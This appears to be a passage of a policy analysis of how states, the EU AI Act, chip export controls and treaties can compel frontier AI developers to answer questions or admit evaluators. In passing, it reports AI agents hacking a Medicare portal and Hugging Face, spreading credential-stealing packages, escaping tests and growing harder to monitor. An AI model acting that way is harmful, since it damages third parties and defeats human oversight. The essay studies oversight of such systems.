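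The same agencies can both enforce the law and promote innovation. In October the Justice Department set up a task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The task force must also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It absorbs an earlier task force that the department created to challenge state AI laws in court.

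The FTC is now demanding documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened Americans' privacy to satisfy European or British rules. Safety testing is different from censorship, but the US government has also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and opposed binding international rules at the United Nations.

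A home state has understandable reasons to do this. It gets much of the tax revenue and military advantage from its developers, while some of the damage occurs abroad, as with a Medicare portal in Australia. It may also fear that foreign inspectors would leak secrets to a rival. Such a government might still question its developers thoroughly but keep the answers to itself.

The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC give investigative material to foreign agencies that pursue similar consumer-protection cases, and use its own powers on their behalf. An Australian regulator with a suitable case could therefore ask for what the FTC has obtained about the Medicare breach, but the FTC can refuse.

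## What can a state demand when it has only the customers?

A foreign regulator that the FTC refuses to help can still decide who sells to its own public. It can admit developers only if they answer questions, hand over documents or open their models. The EU has gone furthest in setting such conditions, through its AI Act.

### What the AI Act lets the EU demand

Under *Article 2* of the Act, a developer has duties only if it makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Being subject to the Act doesn't in itself require the developer to take part in anything. The article also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. On a plain reading, the EU therefore can't demand to test a model before launch.

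A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before launching a model there. Under Article 54, the representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and gives the AI Office the information needed to check compliance. The EU therefore has someone within reach to answer questions, which Ofcom lacked with 4chan. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

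The European Commission, the EU's executive, which includes the AI Office, can then ask for documents and answers. Under *Article 91*, in the Commission's consolidated text of the Act, a request must state its purpose and deadline and warn of fines for misleading information. The developer "shall supply" what the request asks for. The developer's lawyers can reply, so the article doesn't require a chief executive to appear. Attendance is the lightest level of participation, yet it is the one these powers don't secure. Anthropic appeared before a European Parliament committee on 14 July 2026, but a member of its technical staff answered, according to White in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

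Article 92 covers access to models. The AI Office may evaluate a model to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of member states. It can appoint outside experts and request access through an API, which lets other software use the model, or by other technical means, "including source code". The article doesn't mention the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so a demand for a copy of them could end up in court.

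None of these articles lets officials enter a developer's offices or data centres. But the AI Office has a separate power over some AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) built by the same company as the underlying model. It can inspect the company's premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In practice this probably means only the company's European offices.

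Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The article relies on the developer to remove its own model. If the developer refused, officials would probably have to use their powers over AI systems or go to court to cut off its chatbot.

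The penalty for refusal is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 101* allows it for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a requested measure. The Commission has to let the company respond to its preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum is the same for all four offences, so a developer with something serious to hide may think that refusing access costs no more than being caught, unless the Commission fines it for both.

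### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office had to rely on developers' offers until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on Mythos. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

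Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the August requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. One set asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had neither published a proper summary of their data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

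The term "simple request" is confusing. A company may lawfully ignore a simple request about an AI system, but Mondaq treats requests about models as binding, and the wording of Articles 91 and 101 supports that reading.

On 9 November Virkkunen said that the largest companies had answered and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. Three days earlier the Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models caused them, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their practices since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In ECO's account, Virkkunen said an investigation could come later, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had already called the earlier requests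 an investigation.

By early December there was no public sign of a compulsory evaluation, a restriction or a fine. An open letter to EU leaders in November asked for all three where necessary. Its signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit.

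OpenAI and Anthropic might have answered without the threat of fines. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), both told the Commission about their July incidents before the public knew and before the Commission could fine them. They already had a legal duty to report serious incidents, but nobody could yet enforce it.

OpenAI's reporting was also selective. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office and hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare breach.

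It may have had a legal excuse. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The Act's drafters had finished products in mind, and "property" seems to mean physical things, so a break-in that damages only data might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts.

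Unreleased models, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, are a harder problem. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in that attack, and OpenAI released it on 9 July while the incident was under way. Punto Informatico reported that, according to a Commission official, the EU would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the European market. Some lawyers argue that a model intended for Europe must comply from the start of development, though enforcement would wait until launch. A developer could contest either reading. If it won, the EU would have little authority over an incident like this one until the developer had something on sale.

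### Signing the Code of Practice, or refusing

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said at the time that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

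Meta still has to obey the Act and must show its compliance some other way. The Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and says it will mostly check whether they keep to the Code, so Meta can probably expect more questions than signatories will get. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, so signatories can argue for a smaller one. There is no public sign that Meta has been fined or has lost sales for refusing to sign.

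Refusal seems to have had few consequences so far. The AI Office could add to them by choosing Meta for an early evaluation, if it had grounds for one under Article 92.

### When compliance pays

A developer that receives a costly demand can comply, leave the market, or stay and refuse. Let C be the cost of complying and M the developer's profit from the market. F is the fine for refusing, p the chance that the state collects it, and r the chance that the state bars the developer from the market. Complying earns the developer M − C and leaving earns it nothing. Refusing earns M − pF − rM on average. Complying is therefore the best choice only if C is below both M and pF + rM.

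Take an invented developer with worldwide turnover of €40 billion, which makes the maximum fine €1.2 billion. It earns €1.8 billion a year in Europe, and it puts the chance of paying the fine at 0.5 and of exclusion at 0.2:

pF + rM = (0.5 × €1.2bn) + (0.2 × €1.8bn) = €0.96bn

The developer will comply with any demand that costs less than €0.96 billion. If a demand costs more, it will stay in the European market and refuse, because it still expects to keep €0.84 billion of its European profit.

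Answering a questionnaire might cost a developer €5 million in lawyers' and engineers' time, and a fine with a 1% chance of being collected would be enough to justify that. Opening the model to evaluators could cost much more. Suppose the developer values its model at €50 billion and thinks access brings a 1% risk of a leak that destroys this value. The expected cost is €0.5 billion, so it complies. If it puts the risk at 2.5%, the expected cost is €1.25 billion and it refuses. This may be why the EU got its answers fairly easily, and it suggests that we can learn little from those answers about how developers would respond to a demand for access.

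Stronger enforcement helps only up to a point. If the developer were certain to pay the fine and had a 0.5 chance of exclusion, refusing would cost it €2.1 billion, but it would leave the EU rather than pay more than €1.8 billion to comply. A developer with no sales or assets in the EU has no market there to lose (M = 0) and would not have to pay the fine (p = 0). Its threshold is therefore zero, and it has no financial reason to comply, however large the fine.

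Real managers have to guess p and r, because the Commission hasn't yet used its heavier powers on a model developer. They may also care about their reputation or future European profits. An early fine or evaluation would change many companies' estimates at once. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

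### Countries with smaller markets

Suppose a country's market is worth €90 million a year to the same developer, a twentieth of what Europe's is worth. The developer won't spend more than that to stay there, whatever penalties the law sets. That is plenty to pay for writing reports and answering questions, but it would not compensate for even a small risk to the model itself.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked at what such places have written into their rules. By a middle power they mean a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but has enough of a market, regional influence or regulation to affect how companies use the models. Their sample includes the EU. They searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance and strategies, as of 30 July 2026, for provisions on four subjects:

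- assessing systemic risks;
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them;
- prohibiting some uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions covered what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so officials mostly have to wait for somebody to misuse it. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated, though Australia's planned law would.

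A binding law can also carry penalties too small to force compliance. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local agent, much as the EU does. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. That amount is negligible for a large developer, so only the prospect of losing Korean business or annoying Korean officials could make it comply with a burdensome demand.

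Schwab and colleagues set out to test an argument by the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who thinks middle powers should give up on constraining frontier development and instead regulate how people use AI. He points to repeated delays to the AI Act and the political fragility of enforcing it against American companies. He thinks extraterritorial rules worked when few politicians paid attention to them, which is no longer the case.

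He is probably right about burdensome demands, at least for countries acting alone. He seems too pessimistic about demands that are easy to meet, since the AI Office sent its questions within weeks of getting its powers and received answers. Rules on use would also do little about an agent that escapes from a test, because the developer has no customers at that point for the rules to cover.

### Do European rules spread?

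Smaller countries would need less leverage of their own if developers followed European rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels Effect in 2012. It may happen because a company finds one worldwide standard cheaper than several, or because other governments copy the EU's law.

European data-protection law is the usual example. Companies rebuilt the way they stored and processed personal data, and many then had little reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. Schwab and colleagues review a recent counterargument that companies can confine compliance to one market more easily for AI than for data protection. The model is the expensive part and can stay the same everywhere. Only the paperwork changes, so a developer can give Europeans a full risk assessment and other customers the minimum.

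In 2023 the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. The authority got real changes by controlling access to the market, but OpenAI could limit most of them to particular countries.

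The Code's safety measures, however, mostly concern the model itself. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, everyone who uses that model gets the refusal, unless the developer pays to maintain a second version. Similarly, a dangerous ability found by testing a model in Brussels is also present when people use that model in Nairobi. But many safeguards are separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and a developer can switch those on in only some countries.

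So the claim holds best for changes made in training and for knowledge about the model. It is weaker for filters, and weakest for reports and access, which the EU receives and may keep to itself. However, the Act lets European regulators share confidential information with foreign regulators, including American ones, if suitable agreements are in place.

Even when a developer complies in only one jurisdiction, other countries can benefit, because this lowers C, the cost of complying with the next regulator's request. Once a developer has written a long risk report for the AI Office, sending a copy to Australia or Kenya might cost it €1 million in legal checks, well within what a state with a €90 million market can demand.

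Governments show less sign of copying the EU. California's SB 53 uses different categories of harm, and no other jurisdiction in the sample of twenty has a binding equivalent of the EU's duty to evaluate models. Caputo and colleagues hoped in 2024 that a good British law might have its own "London Effect", but Britain hasn't passed such a law yet.

### Ways around the market

Once a developer publishes its model's weights, it can't recall the copies, even if the EU fines it. If the developer also bars Europeans from using the model, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that builds it into a European product as the provider, so the duties can fall on a business that knows little about how the model was trained. Meta imposed a similar restriction in September 2024, when its licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU, though they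 could still use products that other companies had built on those models.

Developers can also delay a European launch. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish data regulator said it hadn't received enough information. Google launched it a month later with extra privacy controls. The delay helped the regulator, because Google wanted the customers and had to answer the regulator first. A long delay is more of a problem for the regulator, because European businesses may blame it while they wait for a tool their competitors already have.

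The same pressure makes outright exclusion hard to threaten. Removing a leading model from the EU would disrupt companies, hospitals and public offices that depend on it, so a developer may reasonably assume that r is small. The Commission could more believably threaten to leave the current model on sale but hold back its successor until evaluators had seen it, which would cost the developer new revenue without taking anything away from existing users.

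### Retaliation by the home state

A developer's home state can punish the market state for enforcing its own law. Soares reported that when the European Commission fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The US State Department had already barred five Europeans from the country in December 2025 over what it called censorship. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online content.

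Canada gave way under this kind of pressure. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on digital services that would have fallen mostly on American companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. The dispute was about money rather than safety, and Canada depends on American trade far more than the EU does. But many middle powers that might want to question OpenAI or Anthropic are closer to Canada's position than to the EU's.

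Retaliation can weaken a law without changing it. Suppose the invented developer decides that fear of tariffs has halved the chances of both a fine and exclusion. Its threshold falls from €0.96 billion to €0.48 billion, so it now refuses the demand for model access, which would cost it €0.5 billion. Retaliation would also hurt others, such as carmakers and farmers, who would lobby against enforcement even if they had no view on AI.

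The EU hopes the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make Washington more willing to discuss common rules, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress offered a chance to do this but would take time. Trump can still refuse visas and, within the limits of American trade law, impose tariffs.

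## Can chips and cloud computing be used to bring developers in?

A developer can keep training models without European customers, but not without chips. Suppose the invented company, with its €50 billion model, saw a 5% chance that refusing a demand would end its chip supply and make the model worthless. It would accept any demand costing less than €2.5 billion, including the demand for model access that it refused the EU at €1.25 billion.

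Only a few companies would have to cooperate to carry out such a threat. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips have only one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive equipment controlled by nuclear exporters has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The most advanced AI chips make up only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so officials could leave nearly all of the trade alone. Belfield adds that developers gain little by stockpiling chips, because new generations soon make the old ones uncompetitive. A supplier state that let one order through could therefore still threaten to refuse the next.

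Officials can also estimate how many chips a large model needs. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 from 2022 manages in training, the sum is:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer that wants to finish in 100 days therefore needs about 29,000 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost nearly $900 million. With cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, so both the purchase and the building would be hard to hide. Chips twice as fast would halve the number needed.

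### What cloud companies know, and what they can refuse

Compute providers can take part in a safety forum themselves. A parliament can question their executives, as the US Senate did with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and a host state can inspect their data centres. Their billing records already include how many chips a customer used, for how long and how much power the chips drew. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites tests in which software used signals like these to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody had systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work.

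These records contain little information about what a model can do. A cloud company could tell state D's regulator that the developer rented 29,000 chips in May, but the regulator would still need the developer to explain why its agent broke into a hospital.

Governments can also work through cloud companies, by telling them to identify customers, report large training runs or refuse service. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when foreigners trained large models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but hadn't finalised them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Refusing service needs no new technology, since cloud companies already suspend customers who break their terms.

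A customer can avoid a reporting threshold by splitting the work into smaller jobs. According to a calculation Ansari describes, someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs. Cloud companies would have to share records to detect this.

The largest developers are harder to reach because several own their machines. Google and Meta would have no cloud company to report them, so a law would need to cover companies that own their machines as well as those that rent them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI, so they would be reporting on companies whose success they profit from.

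### The law in force

The most far-reaching American measure is the foreign direct product rule. It applies US export law to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant that depends on them. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan using American tools, so a shipment from Taiwan to Shanghai can need a US licence even if it never passes through the United States.

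The US government used a version of the rule against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. It extended the approach to advanced AI chips in 2022. In December 2024 it added two more rules of this kind, partly to hold back China's own chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Foreign manufacturers may resent this claim of jurisdiction, but they comply because they need American suppliers and customers.

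On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to rentals. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Under the new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo.

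The threshold equals the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate assumed above, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers customers much too small to train a frontier model.

The rule also requires suppliers to ask foreign data centres whether restricted companies own or control any of their customers, and a refusal to answer counts against the sale. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns suppliers that the government will presume they know of a forbidden use. The rule covers customers who train models on a restricted company's behalf, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). It can also apply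 to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

So compute providers now have to supply information about who their customers are or risk losing chips, but nobody has to explain whether a model is safe. The bureau will consider licences case by case, and it could in principle grant one on condition that a Chinese developer answered safety questions. That would change the policy, because the rule is meant to keep those companies away from the chips.

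A court might also narrow the new rule. The bureau had previously advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over such services. Congress has not passed the bill, so the bureau's authority for parts of the new rule is unclear, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

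The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that was never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide. The US government can therefore add or remove countries without re-establishing its legal claim over chips made abroad.

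### Bills that have not passed

By early December three more measures had cleared negotiations for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access, which might settle some of the doubts about the November rule.
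- The Match Act would restrict chipmaking tools. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then apply the controls abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor stocks of them.

Of the three, the Chip Security Act comes closest to inspection. The version a House committee approved 42–0 in March did not require location trackers or remote off-switches, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Commerce Department could choose periodic audits instead and would have a year to impose a requirement. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) objects that a company expecting an audit could move the evidence beforehand. The objection is sound, but inspectors could address it by arriving at short notice.

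The industry has said different things in public and in private about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing. On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for American audits. The hearing, the bill and the smuggling scandal all put pressure on the company, and it is hard to tell which of them prompted the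 announcement.

Host states can demand information too. In November Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Malaysia has no frontier developer, but it can shut down data centres on its territory.

### What the hardware is ready to do

Many proposals go further than tracking and would have chips themselves record or limit what developers do. Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI hardware, which include some of these proposals as well as ordinary controls such as site inspections and export licences. These eight give an idea of the range:

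| Mechanism | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Providers report chip-hours, networking and power use | Usable now |
| Site inspection | Inspectors visit data centres and count or test chips | Usable now |
| Customer checks | Providers establish who is renting chips and why | Near-term |
| Location checks | A chip answers timed signals from servers in known places | Near-term, using software |
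| On-chip meters | A chip counts its operations and may stop at a limit | Needs research |
| Proof of training | A developer saves snapshots of the training run, and inspectors rerun samples | Needs research |
| Off-switches | A chip stops working unless an authority renews its licence | Needs research |
| Joint approval | Several governments must sign electronically before a run starts | Speculative |

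Location checks rely on the speed of light. If a chip responds to a server's coded challenge within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could cost less than $1 million over several years.

A domestic regulator can do a lot with the mechanisms that are usable now or nearly ready. It can compare a cloud company's records with its electricity bills, send inspectors and punish the company for lying. A treaty body would have a harder job, because the government that controls the data center might help deceive it. It would therefore want evidence from the chips themselves, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty body most needs are the least developed.

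On-chip meters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, they would be in general use between late 2031 and 2034. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them.

Ansari argues that chips would not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering left traces that inspectors could find. A state could open and alter one chip in a specialist laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive. A backdoor added at the factory would be more serious, since it could affect every chip in a production run.

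One political objection is that an off-switch controlled by Washington could stop a foreign hospital's computers as well as a developer's, and few importing countries would welcome that. Requiring several governments to agree before it is used would reduce the danger, but nobody has worked out the details.

These mechanisms mostly concern training, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage while running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to govern inference, which means running a trained model. Fifteen of these already have a commercial basis, so a domestic regulator could build on systems that cloud companies use today. That is encouraging if the company running the model cooperates, but none of the 20 would be adequate against a state that was running the model itself and wanted to cheat, which is the case a treaty body would worry about. Monitoring millions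 of requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than monitoring a few training runs.

### Chips as a reward for joining

Belfield proposes using export controls to make countries' access to advanced chips conditional on enforcing AI safety standards. The proposal includes two institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set the standards for frontier developers and check whether each country was enforcing them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries that make advanced chips would export large quantities only to countries that passed this check. A country that failed could regain access by complying.

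The pressure would reach developers through their governments. A developer that refused to share its test results or admit inspectors could put its country's chip imports at risk, so the government would have a reason to make it comply. Belfield also suggests that governments let companies accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run only if they submit to oversight. A basic registry to track the chips could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

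Chip-making countries might agree to this because they don't want a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut their own rules. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement could encourage smuggling and, like the nuclear treaty, divide the world into countries that are allowed a dangerous technology and countries that aren't. Big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. China might see it as hostile, but Belfield replies that export controls already shut China out and the agreement would at least give it a way back in.

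That reply has become stronger since 2024. Nvidia has stopped selling even its licensed H200 chips to China, according to Eastland, so renewed access would be a real incentive. But it would be hard to offer, because both American parties want tighter controls. Belfield himself thinks an agency without China is more likely.

The bigger difficulty is the United States. It is home to most frontier developers and designs most of their chips, and its government opposes binding international rules on AI. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply it, but Taiwan depends on American military support and the Dutch company ASML depends on American parts. The bargain would work best on developers in countries that import chips, such as Mistral in France, and worst on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, unless the US government chose to bind them.

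### Chinese chips and smuggled ones

Threatening to withhold chips works only on developers that can't get them elsewhere. Ansari reports conflicting assessments of whether China can make its own, one that it is generations behind in important areas and another that its newest designs are approaching recent Western ones. A game-theoretic study that Ansari reviews found that very strict controls can speed up a rival's own chip industry. Tightening controls may therefore reduce Washington's leverage, and a developer that has already lost access to American chips has little to fear from a threat to withhold them.

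In 2024 Belfield wrote that most assessments considered smuggling relatively small, but later cases make that look optimistic. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. $1 billion would buy about 33,000 H100s at $30,000 each, slightly more than the 100-day training run needs. Smuggled chips might be scattered among many buyers, but the amounts are large enough to matter.

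Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that his bill to reward whistleblowers with 10 to 30% of the resulting fines passed the Senate in May and went to the House. The bill might help, since the people who know where the chips went often work for the companies that moved them.

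### Smaller, scattered and copied models

Developers might avoid notice by spreading a training run over many sites. According to Ansari's hardware paper, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are thought to have many more. One such project exchanged data between sites only every 38 minutes, which made its network traffic harder to recognise. But a developer would still need the same number of chips, or more if spreading them out makes them less efficient. A registry of chips would therefore work better against this tactic than a search for very large buildings.

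Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halves every year, the 29,000 chips become 14,500 after one year and about 900 after five, which a medium-sized company could afford. Frontier developers will probably use the savings to build something more capable, so access to chips would still give leverage over them, but a smaller company could reproduce an older model's hacking skills without anyone noticing its chip order.

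Developers can also stay under a training threshold by using a large, unreleased model to teach a smaller one. Letting a model work longer on each question can raise its abilities after training, using computing that a training threshold does not cover.

Withholding chips has even less effect on models whose weights are already public, because adapting one typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it. In the example above, that is fewer than 290 chips for 100 days. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule also removed a control on exporting certain closed models' weights, although the government had never enforced that control.

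### Data centres in the Gulf and in orbit

When a developer moves its computing to the Gulf, the host government controls who enters the data centre, but the US government keeps some control over the chips. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, except in transactions between preapproved organisations. American officials could ask for audits or customer records before approving an organisation. They would still need Emirati permission to inspect OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi, though they could order OpenAI in California to produce any records it controlled.

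Their leverage could weaken once the chips were installed, because the threat would then mostly be to withhold future deliveries. The Emirates would have more to lose than most countries, because they have invested heavily in becoming a centre for AI. State D has no such leverage, so its regulator would need Emirati or American help to get logs from Abu Dhabi.

Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where solar power is plentiful. Google said in 2025 that it planned to launch two prototype satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. An orbital data centre on the American register would therefore stay under American law, and its owner's staff and offices would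 be on the ground, where a court could reach them.

The choice of register could matter. If an Emirati company launched a data centre into orbit from Florida, both countries could count as launching states and would have to agree which of them registered it. The company might prefer the country with lighter rules, but it couldn't choose alone.

Inspection would be much harder than in Abu Dhabi. Officials could examine the chips before launch, but afterwards they would have to rely on the owner's records and on signals from the satellite. The more experimental mechanisms, such as on-chip meters, would therefore be more useful on a satellite than in a building that inspectors can visit. State D could refuse to license a ground station or radio frequencies on its territory. That might keep the service from its own residents, but the satellite could still train models for everyone else.

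## Can an international body compel a company directly?

An international body usually can't order a company to do anything, even if its authority covers every country. Treaties bind the states that accept them, and those states then bind companies through their own laws. So if D's regulator can't get logs out of Abu Dhabi, an international body usually can't order the company to hand them over either.

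### From treaty to company

Suppose states A, B, C and D negotiate a treaty under which developers must admit international inspectors. Each state has to ratify the treaty (formally accept it) and then, in most cases, pass a statute that requires companies to admit the inspectors. National officials and courts enforce the statute.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a state can stay out. It can also sign and never ratify, or ratify and later withdraw. Even a state that ratifies may have no domestic law to enforce the treaty. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts could not enforce that ruling without a statute, and Texas executed Medellín, one of the 51, that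 August.

After a state legislates, enforcing the statute against companies can be slow. In 1998 Britain ratified an international convention against bribing foreign officials, but no British court convicted a company of overseas bribery until 2009, and Parliament modernised the law only in 2010. AI developers would release many generations of models during a delay that long.

The EU is an exception because its member states have given it power to make laws that bind companies directly. The Commission can therefore fine a developer without a separate law in each of the 27 countries. But this power depends on the members' consent, and national authorities would still have to collect an unpaid fine. No worldwide body has comparable power over AI companies, though the International Seabed Authority signs contracts with mining companies.

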